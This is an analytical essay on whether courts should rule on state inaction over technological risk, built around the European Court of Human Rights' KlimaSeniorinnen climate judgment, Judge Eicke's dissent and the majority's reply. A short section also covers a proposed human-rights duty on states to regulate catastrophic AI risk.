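# Should courts police state inaction on technological risk? Objections from justiciability and the separation of powers, from climate change to AI

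## What a court is asked to do when a state has failed to act

State inaction becomes a legal question when people ask a court to declare that their government has broken the law by doing too little about a danger, such as a polluting factory, a warming climate or a new technology. The court then has to decide whether the government has committed a legal wrong or made a political choice that judges must leave to voters.

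Climate change has produced many such suits. Lawyers who intervened in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) (*KlimaSeniorinnen*) counted more than eighty human rights cases about climate in courts around the world since 2015. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, an association of older Swiss women complained that their government was not protecting them from worsening heatwaves, and won. A newer question is whether the same reasoning could apply to artificial intelligence (AI), which some of its developers regard as a possible threat to human survival.

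### Duties to act, and who decides on them

The European Convention on Human Rights ("the Convention") is a 1950 treaty that binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which lawyers often call the Strasbourg Court, interprets the Convention. A Grand Chamber of 17 judges hears the court's most important cases.

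The European Court of Human Rights has long held that states must protect people from dangers that others create, as well as refrain from harming people themselves. This duty to act is called a positive obligation. It arises under Article 2 of the Convention, which protects life, and Article 8, which protects private and family life and the home. A government can therefore breach Article 8 by letting a private factory poison people living nearby. In environmental cases, the Court expects states to have and enforce rules that fit the danger and cover the licensing, operation and supervision of the risky activity. It also accepts that authorities have limited resources and competing priorities, so the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden.

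A court must first decide whether a question is justiciable, meaning that it is of a kind a court can and should decide. A complaint about fumes from one factory plainly is, but a complaint that the government spends too little on flood defences is less clearly so. People who think a court should decline usually appeal to the separation of powers, the division of public authority among legislature, executive and courts, with limits on each doing the others' work. A judge who orders a carbon tax, for example, is doing parliament's job.

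An international court has a second difficulty because it is outside the country as well as the legislature. The Convention system deals with this through subsidiarity, the principle that national authorities protect Convention rights first and the Strasbourg Court only supervises. The Court also leaves states some room for choice, called the margin of appreciation, which varies with the matter. In KlimaSeniorinnen, it gave states a narrow margin on whether to combat climate change and what targets to set, and a wide one on how to reach those targets. A government that prefers a fuel tax to a ban on oil heating is therefore well within its margin, while one that sets no target is probably outside it. Even where the margin is wide, the question remains justiciable, so the court still hears the case and the state can lose.

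### Why inaction is harder to judge than action

When an official refuses a permit or a parliament passes a ban, a judge can compare that act with the law and, if it is unlawful, strike it down, which restores the earlier position. Striking down cannot remedy an omission, because someone has to create a measure that did not exist before, and many different measures would do.

The Swiss women's original petition called for emissions at least 25% below their 1990 level by 2020 and at least 50% below by 2030. It also asked for specific measures, including a higher tax on heating fuels, stricter building standards in the cantons (the Swiss regions), real emissions data from car importers and the promotion of electric vehicles. Many other packages could have met the same targets. A court that chose among them would be legislating in a fairly literal sense, but if it didn't choose, it might end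 up only telling the government to do better. As a fallback, the women asked for only a declaration that the omissions were unlawful.

The European Court of Human Rights has a settled way to avoid deciding exactly what the authorities should have done. It asks whether they approached the matter with due diligence and considered the competing interests, and it accepts that a state which does not take one measure may still meet its duty by taking another.

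Complete inaction is rare. Switzerland, for example, had a climate statute in force from 2013, with a carbon tax and emissions trading. The complaint was that these measures did too little, and a court needs a standard to judge that. It might take one from the state's own promises, from treaties the state has signed, or from scientific evidence about what would keep people safe. Courts are most comfortable holding a government to its own promises, because the government chose the standard. But this standard is also the easiest for a government to avoid, since it can decline to make any promises.

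The court must also address causation. By the applicants' own figures, Switzerland accounted for 0.18% of the world's cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, so nobody could show that a stricter Swiss law would have prevented a particular heatwave. The Strasbourg Court does not require that proof. It is enough that the authorities failed to take reasonable measures that had a "real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". This test makes claims about omissions possible, but it leaves the judge to estimate what would have happened if the state had acted.

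In the Court's older environmental cases that estimate was manageable, because the harm came from one identifiable source and affected identifiable neighbours. Climate change is a polycentric problem, meaning its parts are so connected that settling one changes all the others, as with setting many prices at once. The Strasbourg judges used the word "polycentric" themselves, since cutting emissions means changing industry, energy, transport, housing and farming together.

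### Three different objections

People who say that judges should stay out of such matters may mean any of three things, and they often run them together.

One objection, from competence, is that courts do not know enough. Judges train in law, depend largely on the evidence that the parties bring, and usually decide once, whereas a regulator can commission studies and revise its decisions when the facts change. The objection is largely empirical, so courts' record with technical evidence can strengthen or weaken it, and better expert advice might partly answer it.

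Expert advice does not answer the objection from legitimacy, which is that courts have no right to decide. Even judges who understood climate science perfectly would not be elected or removable by voters, and a climate target would still distribute costs among taxpayers, industries and generations. A defender of the courts has to identify a source of authority, such as a treaty the state chose to join, and show that it covers such decisions.

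The objection from effectiveness is that a government may respond to a ruling by ignoring it, complying only on paper, or rallying public opposition to it and leaving policy weaker than before. Judges do not ordinarily refuse to find a breach because the losing party might not comply. The objection therefore bears more on whether people who care about the danger should want a ruling than on whether a judge may issue one.

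Judge Tim Eicke, the only dissenter in KlimaSeniorinnen, moved from an objection about competence to one about effectiveness in a single sentence when he doubted whether, given the scientific complexity, the Court could help the fight against climate change rather than hinder it. The difference between these objections matters because answering one can make another worse. A court that leaves every choice of measure to the government partly answers the objection about legitimacy, but it also makes it easier for a reluctant government to comply only on paper.

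### KlimaSeniorinnen, from petition to judgment

The association has more than 2,000 members, whose average age is 73. On 25 November 2016 it and four individual women petitioned the Federal Council (the Swiss government), the environment department and two federal offices. The department rejected the petition in April 2017. It held that the women wanted general rules to reduce emissions worldwide, not a decision about their own legal position, and that they could use their political rights instead.

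On 27 November 2018 the Federal Administrative Court rejected the women's case, finding that climate change did not affect women over 75 differently enough to set them apart from everyone else. Heat also endangers infants, for instance, and warming harms farming and winter tourism. The court added that starting a legislative process, as the women wanted, would not directly reduce emissions, which depended on what legislators and individuals then decided. On 5 May 2020 the Federal Supreme Court dismissed their further appeal. It held that the alleged omissions did not affect the women's rights with enough intensity, and that they should pursue their aim by "political means".

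The Supreme Court sent the dispute back to politics, but it assessed the technical risk in doing so. The judges understood from a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, that warming would reach 1.5°C around 2040 at the current rate. They concluded that there was still some time to keep it well below 2°C. The women later objected that the judges had reached this conclusion themselves, without hearing climate scientists.

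The women applied to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg on 26 November 2020. Eight other governments intervened, including Ireland, Italy and Norway. On 9 April 2024 the Grand Chamber found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated Article 8, and unanimously that it had violated Article 6 § 1, the right of access to a court (European Court of Human Rights, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures*, 2024). Wewerinke-Singh, a legal scholar who intervened in the case, writes in *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) that the Court had never before found that a state violated the Convention by failing to do enough to limit climate change.

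The Court denied the four women standing because none had shown that climate change affected her intensely enough to create a pressing need for individual protection. It granted standing to their association, which could act for its members even if none of them qualified individually.

On the substance, the European Court of Human Rights laid down what it would look for in any state's climate policy:

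- a date for carbon neutrality, with a figure for the emissions still allowable until then;
- intermediate targets;
- evidence that the state is meeting them;
- regular updating in line with the best available evidence;
- timely and consistent action.

A shortfall on one point would not necessarily put a state in breach. Switzerland fell short on several.

Switzerland's law aimed to cut emissions by 20% by 2020, although the Federal Council had noted in 2009 that, according to the science, industrialised countries needed to cut theirs by 25 to 40%. The country missed even the 20% target, as emissions from 2013 to 2020 averaged only about 11% below the 1990 level. In June 2021 voters rejected a revised statute with a target for 2030, and parliament extended the old one until 2024 as a stopgap. A new Climate Act, which voters approved in June 2023, set targets from 2031 onwards but was not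 yet in force. That left no legal target for 2025 to 2030, and the concrete measures were to follow "in good time".

Switzerland had also not worked out a carbon budget (the total it could still emit) or any equivalent figure. The government replied that there was no established method for calculating one. The Strasbourg judges rejected this argument, noting that Germany's Constitutional Court had already rejected a similar one. They also faulted the Swiss courts under Article 6 for dismissing the association's case without engaging seriously with it or with the scientific evidence.

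The Court ordered Switzerland only to pay the association €80,000 in costs. It did not specify any measures or a percentage by which emissions had to fall. It left the government to choose its remedy, supervised by the Committee of Ministers, a body of government representatives that checks whether states carry out Strasbourg judgments. The women's lawyers had told the Court that it should not specify the measures.

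### The same claim for AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. The argument begins with the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental treaties, which holds that where harm may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures. Druzin and colleagues consider this a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment, though they acknowledge that tribunals and scholars disagree on both points. They combine it with the state's positive obligation to protect life. Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, but states must protect people from what companies do, and the Strasbourg Court has applied that duty to hazards such as a waste site and a reservoir near people's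 homes (in both cases disaster had struck before the residents sued). An obvious obstacle is the Court's test in policing cases, which requires a "real and immediate risk" to particular people. In response, Druzin and colleagues cite a general comment on the right to life by the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors a different treaty. The comment extends the duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and endorses a precautionary approach to environmental damage. From this they infer a duty to act against any large and grave but uncertain threat to life, and they expect litigants to take it to human rights tribunals, as climate campaigners have done. The extension from environmental damage to AI is their own, and they accept that the human rights system has not yet addressed extinction from AI and that scientists disagree about how likely it is. The association in KlimaSeniorinnen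 did not face a comparable scientific dispute, because neither Switzerland nor any of the intervening governments contested the IPCC's findings.

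## Judge Eicke's argument that the Court exceeded its role

Tim Eicke was the British judge on the European Court of Human Rights from 2016 to 2025. According to *Tim Eicke*, the Court's official biography of him, he had earlier sat on the boards of two organisations that worked to protect individual rights through the law. In KlimaSeniorinnen he agreed with the other sixteen judges that Switzerland had denied access to a court, but disagreed with them about Article 8 and the association's right to sue. His 70-paragraph opinion is annexed to the judgment.

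Eicke accepts the science of climate change, its gravity and its urgency. He writes that every tenth of a degree of warming adds to the damage and that many of the necessary steps are overdue (paragraph 5). He quotes the European Environment Agency's warning that, without decisive action, heatwaves would kill hundreds of thousands of people and coastal floods could cost more than €1 trillion a year (paragraph 6). He disagrees only about what the Court can do about it "at this point in time", so evidence of how serious the danger is does not answer his argument.

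### What judges may read into the Convention

Since 1978 the Strasbourg Court has read the Convention in the light of present conditions and not only those of 1950. Lawyers call this evolutive interpretation, or describe the Convention as a "living instrument". In *Climate Change and the Convention* (2020), a lecture given three weeks before the Swiss women applied to Strasbourg, Eicke called evolutive interpretation fundamental to the Court's approach. He thought the leaders of the Council of Europe were probably right to expect it to help with new technology as well as threats to the environment. The legal scholar Richard Ekins, who shares Eicke's criticism, contrasts him on this point with Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British judge of the 1970s who opposed evolutive interpretation (*Strasbourg's absurd climate ruling will see environmental policy annexed by the courts*, 2024).

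Eicke argues that the majority exceeded limits the Court had set for itself. Judges may interpret the rights in the Convention and its protocols (later treaties that add to it), but they may not use evolutive interpretation to derive a right that the states left out at the start, especially one they left out on purpose (paragraph 18). The Court stated that limit in 1986, when it refused to find a right to divorce in the right to marry.

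He argues that the states' continued omission of environmental rights from the Convention is deliberate, even if nobody thought about them in 1950. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, has called for a protocol on a healthy environment several times since 1999, and the governments have never agreed to one (paragraphs 10 and 19). The eight governments that intervened in the case had not changed their minds. The Strasbourg judge Marko Bošnjak records in *Climate Change* that they all repeated Switzerland's objections that the case would strain subsidiarity and the separation of powers and that the science was too complex for the Court.

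Eicke argues that the majority gave people a right to effective state protection from serious harm caused by climate change, and that this right has no basis in the treaty. He says the majority also gave governments a duty to cut emissions towards net zero within about three decades, and extended that duty to emissions from the goods they import (paragraphs 4 and 65).

The strength of this argument depends partly on why the governments refused a protocol. Eicke reported in his 2020 lecture, but not in his opinion, that they had said the Convention already protected the environment indirectly, through existing rights and the Court's evolving interpretation of them. By refusing a new right for that reason, the governments did not clearly tell the Court to stop developing the existing ones. Eicke could answer that they had in mind cases like the polluting factory, not a duty to reorganise a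 national economy. It also matters whether the majority recognised the same right the governments had refused. A right to a healthy environment might protect a forest that nobody lives near, whereas the right in KlimaSeniorinnen covers only people's own lives, health and quality of life.

Even so, Eicke thinks it goes well beyond the earlier cases under Article 8. Those cases concerned identifiable polluters near people's homes, and a claim failed if the nuisance was negligible compared with the hazards of life in any modern city. He argues that climate change has become one of those general hazards, at least within Switzerland, so the comparison does not help the women (paragraphs 63 and 64). His argument is faithful to the earlier cases, but it has the awkward result that the more people a danger affects, the less any of them can rely on Article 8.

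Eicke also objects to how the majority assessed future risk. In a 2019 case about a road accident, the Grand Chamber had said that the right to life covers activities that by their nature put someone's life at "real and imminent risk". The majority in KlimaSeniorinnen first asked whether an activity was capable of putting life at risk. It returned to imminence only later, citing cases about a flood and about asbestos that, in Eicke's view, show how close a danger has to be (paragraphs 59 and 60). He adds that the 2019 test concerned the duty to provide an effective judicial system, not the duty to pass protective laws, which the majority imposed (paragraph 61). Since the judges did not decide whether Switzerland had breached the right to life, this objection weakens their reasoning more than their result. It would matter much more to a claim that rests on the right to life alone, such as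 the one Druzin and colleagues propose for AI.

On standing, Eicke accuses the majority of in effect allowing the *actio popularis*, a suit that anyone may bring in the public interest without having suffered personally, while claiming to exclude it as the Court always has. By turning away the four women and admitting their association, he writes, the majority chose the "worst of both worlds" (paragraph 41). He could have accepted an exception if no individual was ever likely to prove enough harm from climate change (paragraphs 39 and 40), but the majority held only that these four had not brought the evidence. Yet an association may now sue even if none of its members would qualify to sue individually, and it may also sue on behalf of non-members (paragraph 45). The Court has since kept the exception narrow. In January 2025, as Wewerinke-Singh recounts, it refused to relax its rules for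 groups that complained of toxic waste dumping in the Campania region of Italy. Eicke, in EJIL:Talk!'s *Human Rights Protection of Non-Human Subjects*, took that judgment to confirm that the exception applies only to climate change. On that reading, an association complaining about AI would need the Court to make a new exception.

Some academic lawyers criticise the majority's method without rejecting its result. In *Zur Konventionsauslegung und zum Begründungsstil des EGMR im Urteil KlimaSeniorinnen*, Stefanie Schmahl (2025) accepts that one can support the outcome politically but finds the method largely unconvincing, both on who could sue and on the merits. She remarks on the judgment's extreme length and on the general statements that the judges placed before many passages, apparently to justify their confidence about climate science and to prepare for new case law. *Klimaschutzjudikatur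 des EGMR*, by Piska and Winkler (2024) of the University of Vienna, calls the judgment a milestone but finds inconsistencies in it, and constructions that have no place in recognised legal doctrine. A shorter and better-argued judgment might have satisfied Schmahl, whereas Eicke thinks that no argument could have reached this result from the text of the Convention.

### Twenty-one experts and 297 pages

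Eicke also argues that the Court lacks the means to do what the majority took on. He cites the United Nations' reviews of Switzerland's climate reports. Shortly before the Court adopted its judgment, a UN team was due to examine the latest Swiss report, which ran to 297 densely typed pages. For an earlier submission, the UN had used 21 experts from different countries to cover general matters, energy, industry, agriculture, land use and waste (paragraph 12).

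Neither the Strasbourg Court nor the Committee of Ministers has anything comparable (paragraph 13). The Court's judges do not normally work through scientific evidence in detail (paragraph 11). Eicke therefore doubts that either body can check whether a state has adopted measures capable of limiting climate change and is applying them effectively.

The comparison is a weaker objection to the judgment itself than the figures make it seem. The Court needed no expertise in climate science to see that Switzerland had set no carbon budget, and the authorities had acknowledged missing their 2020 target. Judges can also read the conclusions of the UN's experts without repeating their work. But the majority also requires states to keep their targets up to date with the best available evidence, so a government that complies today could be in breach in ten years, with its policies unchanged, because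 the evidence has changed. Someone would then have to decide what the best evidence was. Eicke calls the Court "ill-equipped and ill-suited" for that assessment (paragraph 67), and he is most persuasive about cases in which the experts disagree or nobody has yet commissioned a review.

### Night flights, a referendum and the climate treaties

Eicke's argument about democracy starts from the Court's cases on noise at Heathrow airport. In 1990 the Court called aircraft noise a "difficult social and technical sphere", and in 2003 it found that the British government's policy on night flights was within its margin of appreciation. The judges in the 2003 case reasoned that national authorities have a direct democratic mandate and know local needs better than an international court does. On general policy, where people in a democracy may reasonably disagree, the Court should give special weight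 to the domestic policymaker's view (paragraph 20).

Climate policy is far more complicated than policy on night flights, yet the majority gave states less discretion in setting climate targets. It cited the gravity of the threat and the general agreement on carbon neutrality as a goal. Eicke finds that explanation "wholly inadequate" (paragraphs 66 and 67). The Court had deferred to governments because such questions are technically and socially difficult, and a graver threat doesn't make them easier. One can reply that the stakes also matter. Later governments can't easily remove carbon dioxide from the air, whereas they can end the sleep loss from a bad night-flight policy by changing it.

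Eicke also argues that social and economic policy requires a careful balance between competing rights and interests, many of which belong to people who are not before the court (paragraph 20). For example, a stricter Swiss target would affect what lorry drivers and tenants in oil-heated flats pay for fuel, but they had no lawyers of their own in Strasbourg.

In June 2021, Swiss voters rejected a revised CO2 Act that contained a target for 2030, so the gap in the law that the majority counted against Switzerland was partly the voters' doing. Eicke warns that the Court must take great care not to appear to treat an expression of the people's will as a ground for finding a violation (paragraph 21). He does not mention that voters approved the Climate Act two years later. Together, the two votes suggest that the Swiss objected to one package of measures and not to climate policy as such. That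 weakens his example, but a court still has to explain what entitles it to hold a state in breach over a gap that a popular vote left open.

Governments had also made a collective choice in the climate treaties. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the richer countries accepted binding emissions cuts. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, states deliberately chose instead to let each set its own contribution, according to its responsibilities and means (paragraph 14). The Strasbourg Court, by contrast, exists to enforce a common minimum standard, the same for Switzerland as for Moldova. Eicke finds the two approaches hard to reconcile, and with reason, because a level of effort that is modest for a rich country may be out of reach for a poor one.

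His other argument from the treaties is weaker. He quotes Germany's Constitutional Court on how heavily the Paris Agreement relies on trust between states, and infers that the Strasbourg Court should act with extreme caution (paragraphs 9 and 10). But he does not explain how a ruling against one state for doing too little would make other states less trusting. The German judges did not infer a need for such caution, since in the same judgment they found Germany's climate statute partly unconstitutional.

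### Whether a ruling speeds anything up

Eicke doubts that a judgment from Strasbourg would help even if the Court had the authority and expertise to give one. Applicants must go through their national courts first, and by the time their case reaches Strasbourg, the legislature has often replaced the law in dispute (paragraph 15). The Swiss case partly supports him, because the judgment came more than three years after the 2020 deadline in the women's petition.

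He also expects litigation to distract governments from legislation and treaty negotiations already under way. After a judgment like this one, officials in every member state must work out what the new duty requires and, if necessary, design measures to meet it. They may then have to defend those measures in court against people who think them too weak. A state that loses faces a long and uncertain period of supervision (paragraph 69). He fears the judgment also gives people false hope that the courts can supply the answer.

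He also has little confidence in the Committee of Ministers, whose members represent the states that, in his view, the majority has subjected to duties they never agreed to. The majority gave the Committee little guidance on what would count as compliance, though more detailed guidance would have taken more of the decision away from the Swiss parliament.

Events in Switzerland since 2024 can partly test these predictions. Eicke cites no climate ruling that had slowed a government down, and his example of a law that changed before judgment concerns British surveillance powers. Three years earlier, he had shown more sympathy for climate litigants. In *Human Rights and Climate Change*, a lecture at Goldsmiths in London, Eicke (2021) said that people should look first to legislatures and governments, but that their deliberations take time the world does not have. He gave the example of France,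 where President Macron had asked 150 randomly chosen citizens for climate proposals and promised to pass them on "without a filter". Critics complained that the resulting bill reflected only a small proportion of the proposals. Eicke was not surprised that concerned citizens went to court hoping for something quicker.

Politics can therefore be as slow as litigation. Showing that rulings do harm would require comparing how fast a government moves after a judgment against it with how fast it would have moved without one. Eicke does not attempt that comparison, and there had been no Strasbourg climate judgment to base it on when he wrote.

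### What Eicke would have accepted

Eicke would have ruled for the four individual women on part of their case, the complaint about access to a court under Article 6, which he would have examined first (paragraph 26). The majority declared the women's Article 6 complaint inadmissible and found a breach only of the association's right. Eicke points out that a Swiss court had recognised that the women had an interest worth protecting, and that the Swiss government had not challenged their standing under Article 6 (paragraphs 24 and 25). In his view, the Swiss courts had wrongly refused to hear them (paragraph 58).

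Judge Eicke agrees with the majority that Article 6 does not entitle anyone to a court that can strike down statutes or compel parliament to pass them (paragraph 53). The women could not use it to demand a higher fuel tax, but they could use it to demand a hearing on whether Switzerland was carrying out its existing climate laws, including on its failure to meet the 2020 target (paragraph 57).

He would also have accepted, "at a push", a procedural breach of Article 8 (paragraph 68). This would have covered access to a court and to the information people need to take part in making climate policy and to check that the authorities comply with it. Lawyers call this kind of scrutiny process-based review, in which a court examines how the authorities reached a decision, including their evidence, consultation and reasons, rather than whether the decision was right. In his 2020 lecture, Eicke had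 described it as the Court's usual approach to environmental policy. The state must carry out proper studies, give the public access to the results, and let the people affected appeal to a court. The Strasbourg judges question the national authorities' conclusion only in exceptional circumstances.

A ruling on these lines would have required the Swiss courts to hear the case properly, with a missed target on the record. It would have done much less against a government that studied the danger carefully, published everything, consulted widely and then decided to do very little. Eicke thinks that decision belongs to politics, however bad it is, at least until the states agree otherwise.

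In March 2024, weeks before the judgment, a Council of Europe committee adopted a draft report on whether a new instrument on human rights and the environment was needed and feasible. Judge Eicke thought the Court should not have got ahead of such work. He would also have considered the climate question in a later case with applicants who could show direct harm, or if a national supreme court had asked the Court for an advisory opinion (paragraph 43). He writes that the majority "tried to run before it could walk". A new protocol would remove his objection about interpretation, but the Court would still have no team of experts.

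### How much of the argument applies to national courts

Eicke writes about his own court, and much of his argument does not apply to national courts. The argument from the missing protocol depends on what states agreed in a treaty, whereas a national court can rely on its own constitution. He accepts that an express provision makes a difference, citing Article 20a of the German Basic Law, which requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations (paragraph 42). He also notes that states are free to protect rights more generously than the Convention requires (paragraph 20). Strasbourg alone faces the difficulty of setting one minimum standard for 46 countries and the prospect of being the first court to examine complicated evidence, which may happen when a country's law does not allow associations to sue (paragraph 50).

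Eicke's argument has more force against a national court that relies on the Convention itself, as the Dutch Supreme Court did in 2019 when it upheld an order to cut emissions in *Urgenda* on the basis of Articles 2 and 8. If Eicke is right that these articles contain no such duty, a national court may still impose one, but it must base it on domestic law.

His argument from democracy applies to national courts almost unchanged. He writes that when social and economic policy requires a balance between competing interests, courts in general, not only his own, should defer to the legislature and the executive (paragraph 20). In his 2020 lecture, Eicke treated subsidiarity as the international counterpart of the separation of powers. He cited *Juliana*, a climate suit against the United States government. In January 2020, a federal appeal court ordered a lower court to dismiss the suit. The majority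 reasoned that any effective plan would require many policy decisions, such as how much to invest in public transport and how quickly to move to renewable energy, and that the Constitution left these to elected representatives.

The argument about expertise applies only partly to national courts. National judges can often hear witnesses, appoint experts and spend months on one case, which the Strasbourg judges rarely do. But applicants have to try their national courts first, so Eicke assumes that those courts will also have to apply the majority's list of requirements (paragraph 67). They may therefore be the first to decide whether a country's targets still match the best available evidence.

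National courts usually reach a decision sooner than Strasbourg and have stronger means of enforcing it, so the complaint about delay has less force against them. But enforcement can lead to open conflict with the government. Eicke described a German case in which the state of Bavaria had persistently refused to carry out court decisions on nitrogen dioxide in the air. A Bavarian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether it could, or even must, detain the responsible officials. Eicke worried that a government that ignores judgments damages the standing of the courts and, in the end, the rule of law.

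## How the Court and its defenders answer

The majority wrote no reply to Judge Eicke, but Switzerland and the governments that supported it had already raised most of his objections. The European Court of Human Rights devoted 48 paragraphs (410 to 457) to its own role and to what makes climate change different before it set out who may bring such a case. It conceded that fighting climate change takes legislation, that legislation in a democracy depends on elected bodies, and that judges cannot replace those bodies. The majority and Eicke disagree about how much that leaves for a judge to do.

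### Whether the right is new

Switzerland and most of the intervening governments argued that evolutive interpretation should not turn the Convention into a means of enforcing climate policy. The Court replied that it has authority to enforce only the Convention (paragraph 454). No article protects the environment as such, so a complaint must involve harm to people (paragraphs 445 and 446). The Court also declined to decide whether growing international recognition of a right to a healthy environment had created a legal duty (paragraph 448). On the majority's account, therefore, the judgment does not add that right to the Convention, which governments had chosen not to do.

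Defenders of the judgment go further and call it largely orthodox. The Court has decided environmental cases for decades. Winter (2024), in *Climate Protection before the European Court of Human Rights*, lists disputes over tanneries, a rubbish tip, a gold mine, a nightclub and a nuclear test site, among others. By 2024 the Court had established that Article 8 covers a serious enough risk of harm as well as harm itself. The core of the state's duty was due diligence, which requires a serious and timely effort but not a guaranteed result. Defenders see KlimaSeniorinnen as adapting the same duty to a larger danger. The only real innovations they concede are its approach to the standing of associations and its attention to future generations.

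The judges themselves were less sure that the case resembled earlier ones. They called the issues unprecedented and wrote that it would be "neither adequate nor appropriate" to transfer the earlier case law directly (paragraph 422), which had dealt with single polluters and their neighbours. One can still argue that the right is old and only its application is new. But requiring a whole country to reach net zero within about three decades is a much larger step than making a steelworks clean up, and continuity with earlier cases does not justify that step by itself.

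Winter, who acted as counsel for interveners in the case, asks how facts can change what a legal text means. In his view, global warming explains why judges are looking at Article 8 again but is not in itself a legal reason to read it differently. He finds that reason in the principle of effectiveness, the Court's long-standing rule that Convention rights must be practical and not illusory. If an old reading of a right no longer protects people against the dangers they face, judges may adjust it. This is a better argument than a bare appeal to the "living instrument", because it gives a condition for adopting a new reading. But it has no obvious limit, since any danger grave enough would justify a new reading. Eicke's rule against adding rights that the states left out is meant to set one.

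The majority instead looked for a limit in the rules on who may sue. If almost anyone could bring a climate case, people would use the courts to change general policy, which would disturb the separation of powers, but overly tight rules might leave people without recourse even when an obvious failure of government harmed their rights (paragraph 484). The judges therefore set a very strict test for individuals and opened a separate route for associations. The Court has since rejected several climate applications from individuals, and in *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (October 2025) it again turned the individuals away and admitted the organisations.

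### What a judge would have to know

Eicke doubted that the European Court of Human Rights could do work for which the United Nations had used 21 experts. The majority's answer is in how it built its test. For the science, it relied on IPCC reports that no government in the case disputed. It took as fact that human activity is changing the climate, that this threatens Convention rights, and that states know this and can act. It also accepted that the risks are lower if warming stays within 1.5°C and that current global efforts will not achieve that (paragraph 436). To judge a state's own policy, the Court asks whether the authorities have had due regard to five requirements (paragraph 550), and much of this checking consists of reading documents.

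| Requirement | What a judge can check by reading | What takes scientific judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A date for carbon neutrality, and a carbon budget or equivalent until then | Whether the state has fixed a date and a figure | Whether the figure is a fair share of what the world can still emit |
| Intermediate targets and pathways | Whether they exist and leave no years uncovered | Whether they are capable of reaching the overall goal |
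| Evidence of compliance | Reported emissions against the target | Little, unless someone disputes the emissions data |
| Targets kept up to date with the best available evidence | When the state last revised them, and on what evidence | Whether newer evidence calls for a stricter target |
| Timely, appropriate and consistent action | Missed deadlines and gaps in the law | How fast is fast enough |

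Almost everything the Court held against Switzerland, such as the missing carbon budget and the gap in the law, came from the middle column. Even the finding that a 20% cut had been too small, which sounds scientific, came from the Swiss government's own assessment. The two sides also disagreed about several studies that criticised Swiss policy, but the judges said they did not need to settle that dispute (paragraph 557).

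The judges came closest to doing science on the carbon budget. The association had calculated a Swiss budget by dividing the world's remaining emissions equally per person from 2020 onwards, which gave Switzerland 0.44 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. If the country cut its emissions by 34% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, it would use this up by about 2034. The judges set out this estimate and seem to have accepted that Swiss policy allowed more than an equal share (paragraph 569), but they did not adopt the figure. They held that Switzerland had made no attempt to produce a budget of its own.

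Winter describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. The parties disputed the calculations, and the Court could have taken evidence on them. Instead, it faulted the state for having no calculations of its own. That was a fair way to decide the Swiss case, but it will not work against a government that presents its own carbon budget, based on assumptions that suit it. A court would then have to decide whether those assumptions were acceptable, which would put it in the right-hand column.

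Winter himself distrusts carbon budgets. He argues that they depend on debatable choices about temperature limits and fair shares, and that with 1.5°C so close, no free budget is left to divide. He would have each state first identify every feasible measure, then treat the remaining emissions as an unavoidable reserve. This would be harder for judges, who would need to know what is feasible in every sector. He also objects to a recent German amendment that lets cuts in one sector make up for a shortfall in another, so that transport can do without motorway speed limits if industry uses more renewable energy. A court that acted on that objection would be choosing how the state cuts emissions.

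### Aims, means and voters

Eicke objected that the European Court of Human Rights had left governments wide discretion over night flights at Heathrow but less over climate change, a far harder subject. The majority answered by splitting the discretion, reasoning in steps (paragraphs 541 to 543). National authorities have the main responsibility for protecting rights, so they start with a margin of appreciation. But when they balance climate protection against other interests, they must give it considerable weight, because the harm may be severe and irreversible, emissions have effects worldwide, and states have a poor record of dealing with them.

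The Court then gave states a narrow margin on whether to act and what to aim for, because the threat is grave and states have broadly agreed to reach carbon neutrality. It gave them a wide margin on the means, because that choice depends on each country's priorities and resources. The Heathrow case looks different on this reasoning, because governments had made no comparable commitment on night-time noise levels.

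Aims and means are harder to separate in practice. A target of net zero by about 2050 alone rules out many policies, and the Court also looks for intermediate targets and pathways, by sector or by some other method. A government that has decided how much farming and transport must each cut their emissions by 2035 has decided much of its climate policy.

The split also gives the majority an answer about the referendum of June 2021. The Swiss government had told the Court that voters rejected the proposed measures, not the need to cut emissions. The judges repeated that states have a wide margin in choosing measures, but held Switzerland responsible for the gap the vote had left, however the country organises its lawmaking (paragraph 561). Under international law generally, a government cannot excuse a breach by blaming its parliament. Swiss voters may therefore keep rejecting particular climate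 laws, but the country must eventually have one. The majority defends this real limit on the popular vote by arguing that Switzerland accepted such limits when it joined the Convention.

The judges wrote that democracy cannot be reduced to the will of the majority of voters and their representatives, without regard for the rule of law (paragraph 412). In their view, courts complement the democratic process by checking that the other branches keep to the law. The judges admitted that law and policy can be hard to tell apart in this field, and they reaffirmed the deference shown in the Heathrow cases (paragraph 449). But they wrote that a policy that affects someone's Convention rights is "no longer merely an issue of politics" (paragraph 450).

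But a great many policies, including hospital budgets, affect someone's Convention rights. The principle is enough to make a climate case justiciable, but it does not determine how strictly a court should judge the government. The majority needs the split margin for that. Winter adds that courts have their own legitimacy because they examine evidence independently and have to give reasons, whereas politics is a contest of interests and ideas.

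The majority also argued that future generations, who cannot yet vote and have no part in today's decisions, are likely to bear an increasingly heavy burden from today's failures, and that politicians may put short-term interests first. The Court called this an added justification for judicial review (paragraph 420), a modest version of the theory that judges should step in where elections fail a group. It did not give rights to people not yet born, since a state's duties under the Convention extend only to those now alive.

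The argument is a little odd as a reason for hearing this case, because the association represents older women, who do not usually lack voting power. Its statutes say that it also acts for future generations, but it complained of harm to its own members.

Eicke had found the Paris Agreement's national contributions hard to reconcile with a common minimum standard. The Court replied that each state has its own share of responsibility, which depends on its capabilities (paragraph 442), and must define its own path to carbon neutrality (paragraph 547). The common minimum therefore consists mainly of steps every government must take, and Moldova's figures may differ from Switzerland's. The end date can't differ by much, because the Court expects every state to reach net neutrality, in principle within three decades (paragraph 548).

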